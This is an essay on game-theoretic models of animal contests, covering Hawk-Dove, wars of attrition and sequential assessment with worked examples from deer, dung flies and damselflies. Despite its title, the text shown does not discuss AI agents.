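# Mutual assessment in animal contests, and what it implies for disputes between AI agents

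## Fighting ability, the value of the prize, and why most fights stop short

An animal contest is a direct dispute over something only one rival can have, such as a mate, a territory or a piece of food. Sea anemones compete this way for space on a rock, and male ibex for females. Many contests end without a full fight because one rival gives up and leaves. Since the early 1970s, biologists have tried to work out how the loser decides to give up. One answer is mutual assessment, in which each rival compares its own strength with the other's, and the one that judges itself weaker withdraws.

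Contests between red deer stags can end after a display or escalate to a fight. In the mating season, a stag defends a group of females, and other stags try to take them. Rivals begin by roaring and showing their antlers, and sometimes walk in parallel. According to *Stags and antlers*, a guide from New Zealand's deer industry body, Deer NZ, the smaller stag generally moves away at this point if the two differ in body and antler size. If they are equal and neither submits, they fight.

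Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues (1979), in *The logical stag*, reported that up to 6% of rutting stags are permanently injured each year. They also found that stags that win fights father more young, that stags fight hardest where there is most to gain, and that they tend to avoid rivals they are unlikely to beat. Despite this restraint, fights are not rare in the larger deer species, and males are commonly hurt in them. Clutton-Brock (1982) made this point in *The functions of antlers*, in response to earlier writers who had called fights rare.

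Much of the restraint on both sides still needs explaining. The stronger stag roars and walks when it could charge at once, and the weaker stag gives up a chance to breed before the two have made contact.

### Restraint that pays the individual

Until the 1970s, most researchers in animal behaviour thought animals held back in fights because restraint prevents injuries and so helps the species survive. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, thought this could not be the main reason. Selection between whole groups works only in special circumstances, and within a group the winner of a fight passes on more of its genes than the loser, whatever the effect on the species. Yet male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers but do not attack when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. If restraint is that common, it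 should benefit the animal that shows it.

Their tool for checking this was the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone follows it. "Strategy" here means an inherited rule of behaviour, and nobody has to suppose that the animal calculates anything. Payoffs are in offspring. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to an animal that plays I against an opponent that plays J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two things holds:

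- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that a newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that a newcomer which ties against the residents does worse against its own kind than the residents do against it.

The standard illustration is the Hawk–Dove game, set out in its simplest form in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976). A Hawk escalates to dangerous fighting and continues until it is injured or its rival runs. A Dove displays, and retreats if its rival escalates. Suppose the prize is worth V = 4 and an injury reduces a contestant's payoff by 10. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of the prize or the injury, so each one's expected payoff is (4 − 10)/2 = −3. When two Doves meet, they settle the contest by display and each wins half the time.

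| Payoff to the row player | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

A population of only Doves is unstable because each Dove averages 2, while a lone Hawk among them gets 4. A population of only Hawks is also unstable because each Hawk averages −3, while a lone Dove gets 0. The mix settles where Hawks and Doves do equally well, which happens when the share of Hawks equals the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, here 4/10. With 40% Hawks, a Hawk expects 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a Dove expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The result is the same whether 40% of the animals are always Hawks or every animal escalates 40% of the time.

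Injuries account for the drop from 2 to 1.2. Two Hawks meet in 16% of contests, and each time one of them is injured and loses 10. Averaged over all contests, that is a loss of 0.8 per contestant. So individual selection produces restraint, since 84% of contests involve no injury, but it leaves a lot of waste.

Now suppose the animals differ in size, both can see the difference, and the larger one always wins a real fight. Consider the rule "escalate if larger, display and give way if smaller". Each animal is the larger one half the time, so it gets 4 in half its contests and 0 in the rest, a mean of 2. The Doves also averaged 2, but this population is stable. A Hawk that enters it gets 4 from each smaller rival but is injured by every larger one, and averages −3. A Dove averages 1, because it shares prizes with smaller rivals when it could have taken them outright. The gain from the rule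 shrinks as more meetings are between animals of equal size. By Maynard Smith and Parker's formula, the mean payoff is 1.6 if half of all meetings are between equals, and falls back to 1.2 if all of them are.

In this simple model, the weaker animal leaves because it would get hurt and gain nothing by staying, and the stronger one holds back because it doesn't need to fight a rival that is about to leave.

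### From retaliation to measurement

In the 1973 article, Maynard Smith and Price had explained restraint differently. They ran a computer simulation with five strategies, in which a win scored +60 and a serious injury −100. All the contestants had the same fighting ability, so they had nothing to compare. Retaliator, which fights conventionally until the opponent does something dangerous and then replies in kind, did best. Retaliators averaged 29.0 against each other, while a Hawk among Retaliators averaged −18.1. In *Game theory in biology*, a fifty-year review, Leimar and McNamara (2023) trace the idea to Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well.

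Retaliator does not strictly qualify as an ESS under the article's second condition. Mouse, a strategy that never fights dangerously and flees from anyone who does, earned 29.0 against Retaliators, the same as Retaliators earned against each other, and the two strategies also tied against Mouse. Mice can therefore become more common by chance, and once they make up more than 7% of the population, a variant that probes for weakness does better than plain Retaliator. The conclusion also depended on the penalty for losing unhurt, which Maynard Smith and Price set at zero on the view that a male that retreats can try for another mate. They noted that if the penalty for retreat were as large as that for serious injury, Hawk would win. Leimar and McNamara take the main lesson of the following decades to be that how dangerously an animal should fight depends more on its prospects after the contest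 than on any threat of retaliation.

The 1973 article makes a point near its end that the simulation had not used. An animal that is good at pushing is probably good at goring too, so each rival can learn from conventional fighting how the other would do if the fight escalated. The zoologist Geoff Parker had been developing this idea independently. It grew out of years of watching male dung flies struggle over females on cowpats, as Parker recalls in the foreword to Hardy and Briffa's *Animal Contests* (2013). In the 1974 paper *Assessment strategy and the evolution of fighting behaviour*, Parker argued that behaviour such as pushing with antlers evolves because it predicts who would win an escalated fight.

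Parker distinguished two things that can make an animal a strong competitor. The first is resource-holding potential (RHP), its ability to win an all-out fight, regardless of how much it wants the prize. *Resource Holding Potential* (Allen and Krofel, 2017) lists body size, weapons, contest experience and physiological condition among the traits that usually make up RHP. The second is resource value (V), what winning the prize is worth to a given rival. An animal with lower RHP sometimes wins, and a higher V is one of the usual reasons.

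Parker's "assessor rule" combines fighting ability and the value of the prize. Suppose rival A values the prize at V<sub>A</sub> and loses c<sub>A</sub> per minute in an escalated fight, while rival B values it at V<sub>B</sub> and loses c<sub>B</sub>. Then B should leave at once if V<sub>A</sub>/c<sub>A</sub> is greater than V<sub>B</sub>/c<sub>B</sub>. Each ratio is the time an animal could fight before its losses exceeded the value of the prize. If A values the prize at 100 and loses 5 a minute, it can last 20 minutes. If B values it at 120 but loses 10 a minute, it can last 12. B should leave even though it values the prize more, because A could still gain from the fight after B no longer could. The rule was an intuition in 1974, but Peter Hammerstein and Parker proved in 1982 that it is an ESS when losses build up steadily and animals only rarely mistake which of them has the larger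 ratio.

Valerius Geist, a field biologist who studied hoofed mammals, objected to this emphasis on restraint. In 1974 he complained that Maynard Smith and Price were keeping alive an old myth of animals that refuse to strike foul blows, even though field studies had shown how dangerous combat was. His criticism is fair as a point about how much restraint animals show, and it fits the deer data above. But Geist too explained fighting by advantage to the individual, and Parker's version predicts serious fights between rivals of similar strength.

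### Three ways in which rivals differ

In 1976, Maynard Smith and Parker analyzed contests between rivals that are not identical. They distinguished asymmetries in payoff (one rival has more to gain), in fighting ability, and in role (such as who arrived first), the last of which affects neither payoff nor fighting ability. They found that, in general, any of the three can settle a contest without escalation, provided both rivals can see it clearly.

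Of the differences that might settle a contest, fighting ability is the easiest to accept. *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (Maynard Smith, 1989) gives the example of funnel-web spiders, which fight over webs. Early in a contest they vibrate the web, which reveals any difference in mass, and the smaller spider retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to a likely loser's back can make it win. The weight presumably doesn't improve the spider's bite, so the information about its mass changed the outcome.

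A cue such as size can settle a contest without a fight even if it predicts the winner poorly. If V is again 4, an injury is again valued at −10, and the larger animal wins only 70% of real fights, a smaller animal that fights back expects 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.8, so it should still give way. The rivals do need good information about the cue, because if both think they are the larger, they fight.

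With the same numbers, the reverse rule, "escalate if smaller, give way if larger", is also stable. A larger animal that broke it would expect 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2, slightly worse than leaving. Maynard Smith and Parker called such rules "paradoxical", and called rules under which the stronger or needier rival wins "common-sense". They doubted that paradoxical rules occur in nature, because evolution is more likely to reach the common-sense rule from most starting points. When size predicts the winner perfectly, the paradoxical rule is no longer stable.

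Role has caused the most argument of the asymmetries. The rule "owner stays, intruder leaves" can in theory be stable even when owners are no stronger and value the place no more than intruders do. It works like a coin toss that both sides accept. Each animal must sometimes be the owner and sometimes the intruder, an assumption of the 1976 model, because an animal that was always the intruder would gain nothing by respecting the rule.

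The evidence is mixed. Maynard Smith and Parker cite an experiment on hamadryas baboons in which one male had 15 minutes to form a bond with a strange female while a second male watched. The second male then left the pair alone. When the experimenter later swapped the males' roles and used another female, the first arrival again kept her. Strength cannot explain both results, because the two males were the same each time. A difference in how much they valued the female might, since the first male had already spent effort on her. Maynard Smith and Parker also describe two male swallowtail butterflies, a species that competes for hilltops, that occupied the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks. When both were released there together, they had a long and damaging fight. Both seem to have behaved as owners, although two weeks on a good hilltop could equally have taught each male what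 it was worth.

The best-known evidence that ownership alone settles animal contests has not held up. An experiment in the 1970s on speckled wood butterflies, whose males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor, found that the current owner of a patch always won. But Leimar and McNamara report that in later field observations, a male that had left its patch for a while typically took it back from the newcomer. In a cage experiment, males that had recently met females near a patch persisted longer in contests over it, suggesting that the value of the patch mattered. In 1989, Maynard Smith still argued that a difference in value is usually irrelevant because ownership would settle the contest without one. His argument is mathematically correct, but Leimar and McNamara's view that owners tend to win mainly because they are stronger or have more at stake seems to describe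 real animals better.

### When the weaker rival should leave

Most of these results rest on comparing what an animal can expect from fighting with what it can expect from withdrawing. Suppose it has a chance p of winning, values the prize at V, and expects to lose c through injury and spent energy and time if it fights. Its expected gain is pV − c if it fights and 0 if it withdraws, so it should withdraw when p is below c/V. For V = 100 and c = 40, the threshold is p = 0.4. An animal with a 30% chance of winning expects to lose 10 by fighting and should withdraw, while one with a 45% chance expects to gain 5 and should fight.

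The same calculation applies to the stronger rival. If V and c are the same for both animals, and the weaker one's chance of winning is 0.3, the stronger one's is 0.7 and only the weaker one should leave. But if their chances are 0.45 and 0.55, both are above the threshold and both should fight. In 1974 Parker called this "an escalation range of closely matched combatants". Parker took an animal's chance of winning to be its own RHP divided by the sum of both animals' RHP. On that assumption, a rival two-thirds as strong as its opponent has a chance of exactly 0.4, which is the threshold, and any weaker rival should give way.

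If c rises to 60, the threshold is 0.6, and two closely matched animals would each rather leave than fight. Neither can use strength to decide which one leaves, so a convention such as ownership could be most useful here.

The threshold also depends on what the animal has at stake. A hungrier rival for which the same food is worth 200 should fight if its chance of winning is above 0.2. An animal that may find no other mate or territory if it withdraws should accept even worse odds, and in the extreme case it should fight to the death. Because c includes only future losses, what an animal has already lost gives it no reason to stay.

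This assumes that the animal knows p, but often it has to find out by fighting. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled a butting match in which the prize is worth 10 and the penalty for losing a round doubles each time, from 1 in the first round to 16 in the fifth. When the stronger ram wins every round, the stable rule is to leave after losing the first. When it wins 70 to 80% of rounds, a single loss is weaker evidence of which ram is stronger, and the stable rule is to stay until losing the third round. When the rams are equally matched, no single rule is stable, and 28% of animals should leave after losing the first round and 72% after losing the fourth. Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, reached a similar but more general result. Selection favours short contests when the penalties of fighting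 are large relative to the prize, when each round reveals a lot about fighting ability, and when the gap in ability is large.

Since p depends on both animals, a rival can estimate it well only if it knows something about the other. The earliest models assumed that it does, as Parker (2019) points out in *So we all choose our own assessment rules?*. In *The mismeasure of animal contests*, Taylor and Elwood describe the advantage of mutual assessment, which is that a weaker rival that detects its inferiority can retreat and spare itself a demanding and futile effort. Under the alternative, self-assessment, an animal gives up when its own effort reaches a limit, without using any information about the rival's strength. This requires much less of an animal's senses, but a weak animal that meets a far stronger one will fight to its full limit and still leave with nothing.

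## Wars of attrition: giving up at one's own limit

Biologists model contests of endurance as wars of attrition, in which whoever persists longer wins. The models differ in what the rivals know about each other, what they lose by continuing, and what makes one give up. In most of them, an animal quits when it reaches its own limit, regardless of its rival's strength. One well-known version does involve a comparison between the rivals, despite its name.

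### Two identical rivals

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, worked out the basic version for displays, which are contests in which the rivals do not touch, or learn little from touching about who would win a real fight. Two identical animals want a prize worth V. Displaying uses up their time and energy at the same rate. Each animal chooses only the most it will spend before it quits, and neither knows the other's limit. The animal with the lower limit leaves first, and by then both have spent that amount. If V is 10 and the limits are 3 and 8, the loser ends with −3 and the winner with 10 − 3 = 7.

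No fixed limit is stable. If the prize is worth 10 and every animal quits at 4, each wins half its contests and averages 5 − 4 = 1, while a newcomer that holds out slightly longer wins every time and gets 6. Higher limits can spread in this way, but once the common limit passes 5, the animals using it average less than 0, and a newcomer that leaves at once does better by getting 0.

A mixture of limits can be stable. Notes on the game, originally written by Jeremy Bulow and revised by another author in 2003 and 2004, derive this mixture from the choice a contestant faces at each moment. Staying a little longer adds to its costs, but the rival might leave in the meantime. Let h be the rival's rate of quitting per unit of cost. Staying long enough to add a small cost dx then brings an expected gain of V × h × dx. If that gain were larger than dx, animals with higher limits would do better and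 become more common, and if it were smaller, animals with lower limits would. The mixture lasts only if the gain equals dx, so h = 1/V.

With V = 10, an animal that is still displaying has a chance of about 10% of quitting during each further unit of cost, however much it has already paid. A constant rate of quitting produces an exponential distribution of limits,

p(x) = (1/V) e<sup>−x/V</sup>,

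with a mean of V. About 37% of the animals are therefore prepared to pay more than the prize is worth. They seldom have to, because the rival usually leaves first, and only 14% of contests go that far. The result is the same whether each animal has a fixed limit or picks a new one for every contest.

Every limit does equally well against this mixture, so a newcomer with a fixed limit m does as well against the residents as they do against each other. Maynard Smith showed that the mixture also meets the second condition for an ESS, because the residents do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against its own kind. The difference is 2Ve<sup>−m/V</sup> − 3V/2 + m. For V = 10, its minimum is about 1.9, when m is close to 7.

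The mixture is stable but very wasteful. A contest lasts beyond a cost of x only if both limits are above x, which has probability e<sup>−x/V</sup> × e<sup>−x/V</sup> = e<sup>−2x/V</sup>. The cost at which contests end is therefore also exponentially distributed, with a mean of V/2. For V = 10, each side's average cost is 5, and their combined cost is 10, the whole value of the prize. Each wins half the time, so each expects a net gain of 5 − 5 = 0. Parker and Thompson (1980) point out in *Dung Fly Struggles* that the average cost is still exactly V/2 if costs build up faster or slower as the contest goes on, as long as they keep rising without limit.

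Maynard Smith pointed out that V is only the difference between winning and losing, so a population playing this way would not burn all the energy in its food by fighting over it. For two animals contesting a piece of food, V is the energy the loser must spend to find another piece. For two birds contesting a territory, it is the difference between breeding there and breeding in the next best place. Contests should therefore be short where alternatives are nearly as good. Even so, the group as a whole would do better if its members displayed for a very short random time and then accepted the outcome.

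Under this model, contests should vary greatly in length, and an animal should display at a constant intensity that reveals nothing about when it will stop. If it revealed a low limit, its rival could wait for it to leave. Maynard Smith found some support in a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish by M. J. A. Simpson. The fish's contests varied widely in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end. Maynard Smith acknowledged that the model did not explain why the fish used so many different behaviours.

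Some of the waste disappears if animals differ in how much they need the prize, even if each knows only its own need. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 11 Web Topics*, a supplement to a textbook on animal communication, describes a 1978 version of the war of attrition in which hungrier animals draw their limits from a higher range. Hungrier animals then outlast less hungry ones and gain on average.

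### When rivals can tell who has the advantage

Real rivals usually differ in strength too, and sometimes they can see the difference. *The asymmetric war of attrition* (Hammerstein and Parker, 1981) models a contest in which each animal has its own value for the prize, V, and its own rate of loss, K. Before the contest, each animal judges which of them has the higher ratio V/K, and is occasionally wrong. The one that judges its own ratio to be lower leaves almost at once, and the other is prepared to persist. This is Parker's assessor rule applied to an endurance contest.

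Staying another minute is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival leaves in that minute is greater than K/V. In the earlier example, A values the prize at 100 and loses 5 a minute, while B values it at 120 and loses 10 a minute. The chance must therefore be above 5% for A to stay and above 8.3% for B. If each thinks the other has a 6% chance of leaving in the next minute, A should stay and B should leave.

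That does not settle the matter, because the chance of leaving depends on what the rivals do. If B never gave up, A would do best to leave at once, so a population could in principle follow the reverse rule, under which the animal with the higher ratio gives way. If both animals instead quit at random, A must quit at a rate of 8.3% a minute to make B indifferent between staying and going, and B must quit at 5% a minute to make A indifferent. A would then stay for 12 minutes on average if B never left, and B for 20 if A never left, so B would win 62.5% of the contests despite its disadvantage.

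Biologists rule out these outcomes by allowing for mistakes. In a population where one side always leaves immediately, there are no fights, so selection has no effect on how long the other side would hold out in one. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein call this untested readiness the "reserve strategy". Once a few animals stay when they should leave, fights occur, and selection adjusts the reserve strategy to what animals lose by fighting and gain by winning.

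Suppose the population follows the reverse rule, so that animals in B's position stay and those in A's position leave. Fights that happen by mistake will adjust the stayers' persistence to B's costs and benefits, and the stayers will quit at about 8.3% a minute. Staying is worthwhile for A even if its opponent quits at only 5% a minute, so animals in A's position gain by staying, and the rule breaks down. Under the common-sense rule, the stayers quit at about 5% a minute, which is too slow for B to gain by challenging them, so the rule holds.

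Most contests in this model end at once. A long fight occurs when both animals think they have the higher ratio, and one of them is wrong. Parker and Rubenstein found that selection for better judgement is weak when the two animals' positions are similar, so these errors are hard to eliminate between close rivals.

This model uses information about the rival, because an animal needs some estimate of the other's V/K to tell whether its own is higher. *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests* (Briffa and Elwood, 2009) and *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap, 2014) both class it as mutual assessment. The benefit of that information is large. Two identical rivals with no way to settle the matter gain nothing on average, while animals that almost always recognise their positions correctly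 avoid nearly all the cost and keep nearly all the value of the prize.

Economists have found the prediction less secure. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that a war of attrition can have a continuum of equilibria, in some of which one side is systematically more aggressive, and they contrasted this with Hammerstein and Parker's result. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, report that the model generally has a continuum of equilibria when both sides have private information. But small changes to the game can single out one of them. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, added either a very distant time limit or a tiny chance that a player is unable to quit. The side that looks weaker in advance then almost always quits immediately, even though it may value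 the prize more. The rare mistakes that the biologists assume have a similar effect, so it seems reasonable to expect the common-sense outcome wherever rivals have some shared idea of who is stronger.

### Limits without comparison

Males of the damselfly *Calopteryx maculata* fight over territories in long aerial contests, and the fatter male usually wins. But rivals can't see the fat, which is inside the body and isn't correlated with anything visible, such as body length or wingspan. American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (1998), by Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams, describes how this puzzle led to a new model. When Jim Marden and Jonathan Waage staged contests between males with unequal fat reserves, the leaner male gave up in more than 90% of them. If the males were comparing strengths, contests between closely matched males should have lasted longer than the rest, but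 they didn't.

In 1996, Mesterton-Gibbons, Marden and Dugatkin published a model of a war of attrition without assessment. Each animal knows its own reserves but nothing about its rival's, and it quits once fighting has used up a certain proportion of them. Suppose every male is prepared to use half his reserves, and two males with reserves of 100 and 80 both use 5 a minute. The leaner one quits after 8 minutes, having used 40, while the fatter one would have lasted 10. The fatter male always wins in this model, so repeated wins by the stronger side are not evidence that either side has compared strengths.

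In this model, the reserves an animal has already used up give it a reason to leave. A male needs reserves after winning to defend the site and attract mates, so the value of winning is proportional to the reserves he has left. The prize is therefore worth less to him the longer he fights.

The best proportion of reserves to spend depends on how much reserves vary in the population. A male that stops too early gives way to leaner rivals that were about to leave, and one that stops too late wastes fat on rivals that would have beaten him anyway. Selection therefore fits the limit to typical opponents, although the male learns nothing about the one he is facing. The rule is stable only if reserves vary enough. The more a male loses by fighting, the larger their standard deviation must be, but it never needs to be much more than half the mean. Among Marden's damselflies it was 51% of the mean,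 which is enough for all but the most extreme losses. At the stable point, males are prepared to spend at least half their reserves.

The damselfly data fit this model only loosely. After further contests, the fatter male's share of wins fell to 86%. Among contests longer than 500 seconds, the loser's remaining reserves explained 29% of the variation in length, and the difference in strength explained 14%. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams called the results inconclusive because both figures leave most of the variation unexplained.

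In all these models, animals display at a fixed intensity. Payne and Pagel dropped that assumption in 1996 with the energetic war of attrition. Each animal still has a limit on the energy and time it will use and no information about its rival's limit, but it can reach its own limit quickly through vigorous displays or slowly through weak ones. Once it reaches that limit, it either flees or attacks.

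The best way to display then depends on which cost rises faster, according to Oxford University Press. If time costs are high and effort costs are low, an animal should give a single display at full strength, and the length of the contest does not indicate stamina. If effort costs are high and time costs are low, it should display as weakly as possible for as long as possible. A long display is a reliable test of endurance only when both costs rise substantially. Animals should then display harder as the contest goes on if time costs accelerate, and less hard if those costs rise more slowly over time. The outcome is stable only if both rivals make these changes together, and the 1996 paper did not explain how they would do so.

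In this model, each repetition of a display adds to a running total. Payne and Pagel's *Why do animals repeat displays?*, published the following year, contrasts this with the idea behind the sequential assessment model, that repetition makes an estimate more accurate.

### When the rival adds to the cost

In a real fight, an opponent's actions also harm an animal. Payne (1998), in *Gradually escalating fights and displays*, added this harm in the cumulative assessment model (CAM). Each contestant knows how much it has lost from its own effort and its rival's actions, and quits when the total reaches its limit. It doesn't consider the harm it has done to the rival, except by noticing whether the rival is still there.

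Suppose the eventual loser has 60 units of reserve and uses 10 a minute through its own exertion. It quits after 6 minutes if the rival does it no harm, after 4 if harm from the rival takes another 5 a minute, and after 3 if that harm takes another 10. The table adds a stronger loser, with 90 units.

| Minutes until the loser quits | Rival inflicts 0 a minute | Rival inflicts 5 a minute | Rival inflicts 10 a minute |
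|---|---|---|---|
| Loser can spend 60 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Loser can spend 90 | 9 | 6 | 4.5 |

Fights last longer when the loser is stronger and end sooner when the winner is stronger, even though neither animal compares its strength with its opponent's. Mutual assessment can produce the same pattern, because a weak animal recognises a large gap in strength sooner than a small one. Briffa and Elwood therefore warn that the length of fights is not enough to show whether the animals compare strengths.

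In the CAM, a shorter fight still takes the full 60 units from the loser. It does benefit the winner, whose own exertions use 10 units a minute, or 30 in a 3-minute fight and 60 in a 6-minute one.

Strength has two components here, endurance and the ability to do harm, and they need not go together. An animal with 60 units of endurance would lose to one with 80 if both used up 10 a minute and neither could harm the other. But if the first animal could also inflict 10 a minute and suffer no harm in return, its rival would lose 20 a minute and quit at 4 minutes. The winner's endurance has no effect on how long the fight lasts, because the fight ends when the loser quits.

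The CAM also covers how hard animals should fight. According to Oxford University Press, if contests are usually brief, the stronger animal should attack hard from the start and the weaker one should flee. If contests are usually long, both should begin gently and the stronger one should escalate faster. In contests of intermediate length, a weaker animal can sometimes win by escalating quickly enough to hurt its opponent before reaching its own limit. These policies are stable only if energy use rises faster than the intensity of the fighting.

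Briffa and Elwood concede that it would seem logical for an animal to judge its rival by the damage the rival's blows cause. They suggest that limited cognitive ability may have kept some kinds of animal from evolving a way to compare themselves with a rival, even though it would be useful.

### Dung flies and the first field test

Parker and Thompson tested the war of attrition by estimating the value of the prize and the cost of fighting, and then timing the contests. They knew of no earlier study that had done this. They used the dung fly *Scatophaga stercoraria*. Males gather at fresh cattle droppings, where females come to lay eggs. After mating, a male stays on the female and guards her until she has finished laying, because the last male to mate fertilises 80% of the remaining eggs. Other males try to take her. In 92–93% of attacks, the attacker withdraws after about a second. But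 if he touches the female, the two males push and pull for possession of her.

Parker and Thompson timed 69 of these struggles in the field, noting whether the female was mating or laying and which male won. They estimated V during mating at 12 to 22.5 eggs for either male. During laying, they estimated it at 12 to 15 eggs for the holder but only 3 to 9 for the attacker, who would have to mate with the female before guarding her, losing time he could have spent finding others. To estimate what a male lost by struggling, they started from the 0.23 eggs a minute that a male gains on average around a dropping, and assumed that struggling used between 5 and 100 times as much energy as searching.

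At first the data seemed to fit the model. Struggles lasted 28.2 seconds on average, and their lengths followed an exponential distribution. The model implied a prize worth between 1.1 and 21.6 eggs, which overlapped with all the direct estimates, but this was weak evidence because the assumed cost of struggling varied twentyfold.

The data no longer fit the model when Parker and Thompson separated the struggles by type. Identical rivals should each win half the time, but holders won 52 struggles and attackers 17. Struggles should also last equally long on average whoever wins, but during egg-laying those won by attackers averaged 37.9 seconds and those won by holders averaged 24.5, or 13.0 without one exceptionally long case. The times for attackers' wins did not follow an exponential distribution. Parker and Thompson concluded that the males were probably finding out their relative size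 during the struggle. An attacker that has touched the female has overcome much of the holder's advantage of position, so he may benefit from holding on and learning more.

In *Dung fly struggles*, a 1981 follow-up, Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker examined how the outcome and length of struggles changed with the males' sizes. The attacker was almost always the larger male, but only 20–25% of struggles ended in a takeover. The holder already had a grip on the female and had more to gain from keeping her. Holders gave up sooner when they had been guarding longer and fewer eggs remained to be laid. Attackers persisted equally long however many eggs remained, apparently because they could not judge the number.

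Attackers gave up sooner when the holder was larger relative to them. Struggles between two small males lasted about as long as those between two large males, but struggles between a large male and a small one differed in length from both. If each male fought to a limit set by his own size, two large males should have fought longer than two small ones. Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker took this as strong evidence that the flies assess each other.

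The CAM, which Payne published 17 years later, allows another explanation. Suppose a small male gives up after losing 60 units and a large one after losing 120. Each loses 10 a minute by fighting, plus 5 a minute if his rival is small or 20 if his rival is large. Two small males fight for 60/15 = 4 minutes, and two large ones for 120/30 = 4 minutes. A small male against a large one lasts only 60/30 = 2 minutes. These invented figures reproduce the pattern in the flies without any comparison of size, so the struggles are evidence against a fixed time limit based on a male's own size but do not show that he judges his rival's.

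## The sequential assessment model: fighting as repeated measurement

The dung fly struggles don't show whether a male judges his rival at all. The sequential assessment model (SAM) describes how an animal could do so during a fight. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar introduced it in 1983, in *Evolution of Fighting Behaviour*. Two strangers begin a contest without knowing which is stronger. Each push, blow or display gives both an imperfect measurement of the difference in strength, and repeated exchanges make the estimate more accurate. The contest ends when one animal has enough evidence that it is the weaker.

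### How an animal forms its estimate

Let θ be an animal's fighting ability minus its rival's, so that θ is negative for the weaker animal. When two stags push, the stronger one usually gains ground, but a slip or a badly timed step can reverse the result. What an animal observes in exchange number k is therefore

x<sub>k</sub> = θ + ε<sub>k</sub>,

where ε<sub>k</sub> is a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each animal makes its own errors, so both can come away from the same push thinking they did better. After n exchanges, the animal's estimate of θ is the average of its observations,

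x̄<sub>n</sub> = (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>n</sub>)/n.

The typical error of this average, called its standard error, is σ/√n. The average of four exchanges has half the error of a single exchange, and the average of 16 has a quarter.

The animal leaves when its average falls below the switching line, a limit that depends on n. Daigle (2001) explains in *Assessment of Swimming Performance, Body Size and Aggression in a Dwarf Cichlid* that the line starts far below zero, because an animal can recognise only a very large difference after one exchange, and rises towards zero as the evidence builds up.

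In *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, Franz, van der Post and colleagues (2011) used a simpler rule in a computer simulation based on the SAM. Each animal adds up its observations and leaves when the total falls below −T, where T is an inherited threshold. After n observations, this means it leaves when their average falls below −T/n. The table shows invented observations for one animal with T = 3 during a fight.

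| Exchange | Observation | Average so far | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.20 | −3.00 |
| 2 | +0.4 | −0.40 | −1.50 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −0.57 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.60 | −0.75 |
| 5 | −1.1 | −0.70 | −0.60 |

The animal leaves after the fifth exchange, even though its average was lower after the first, because an average over more exchanges is more reliable. Suppose σ is 1 and the differences between random rivals also have a standard deviation of 1. An animal that observes −1 in its first exchange then has a 76% chance of being the weaker one. If it averages −1 over four exchanges, the chance is 96%.

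In the basic war of attrition, each animal's limit must be unpredictable, because a rival could exploit a known limit. In the SAM, every animal can follow the same fixed line, and measurement errors make the length of the fight unpredictable.

### Why close matches last longest

In a simplified version of the model, an animal leaves once the difference between the rivals, θ, is twice the standard error of its estimate. If σ is the standard deviation of the error in a single exchange, this takes (2σ/θ)<sup>2</sup> exchanges. With σ = 1, a difference of 1 takes 4 exchanges, a difference of 0.5 takes 16, and a difference of 0.25 takes 64.

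Selection would not produce this rule, because the rule requires the same confidence however long or damaging the fight has already been. Under the rule that Franz and colleagues used, the required confidence falls as the fight goes on. The table compares the two rules, with T = 4 so that they give the same result for a difference of 1. It leaves out the effect of chance on when the total reaches the threshold.

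| Difference in strength | Exchanges needed for two standard errors | Exchanges needed for a total of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 16 |

Closely matched opponents fight longest under both stopping rules, but halving the difference in fighting ability quadruples the length of the fight under one rule and only doubles it under the other. So the SAM's main prediction is that closer matches last longer, and how much longer depends on the exact stopping rule.

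The weaker animal sometimes wins, because the stronger one can have a run of misleading observations and leave first. With σ = 1 and a difference of 1, the stronger animal's first observation wrongly indicates that it is the weaker one 16% of the time, and its average after four exchanges is wrong 2% of the time. For a difference of 0.25, the figures are 40% and 31%.

Close matches also wear animals down the most. Franz and colleagues assumed that each round wears an animal down by e<sup>(rival's strength − own strength)</sup>, which is 1 for equals and more for the weaker of two unequal rivals. In one of their example fights, the difference in strength was 1 and the weaker animal gave up after 3 rounds. At 2.7 a round, its total was about 8. In another, the difference was only 0.3 and the weaker animal's rate was just 1.35 a round, but the fight lasted 13 rounds and its total was about 18.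 A slightly stronger rival can therefore wear an animal down more than a much stronger one. If the animal always fought to its own limit, its total would be the same against either, and the much stronger rival could only make it reach that limit sooner.

### What makes the line stable

At every point in a fight, an animal should stay only if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, is greater than what it expects to lose from then on. The best threshold for giving up is the estimated chance of winning at which staying and leaving are worth the same. If the prize is worth 100 and the animal expects to lose 8 more by staying, that threshold is 8%.

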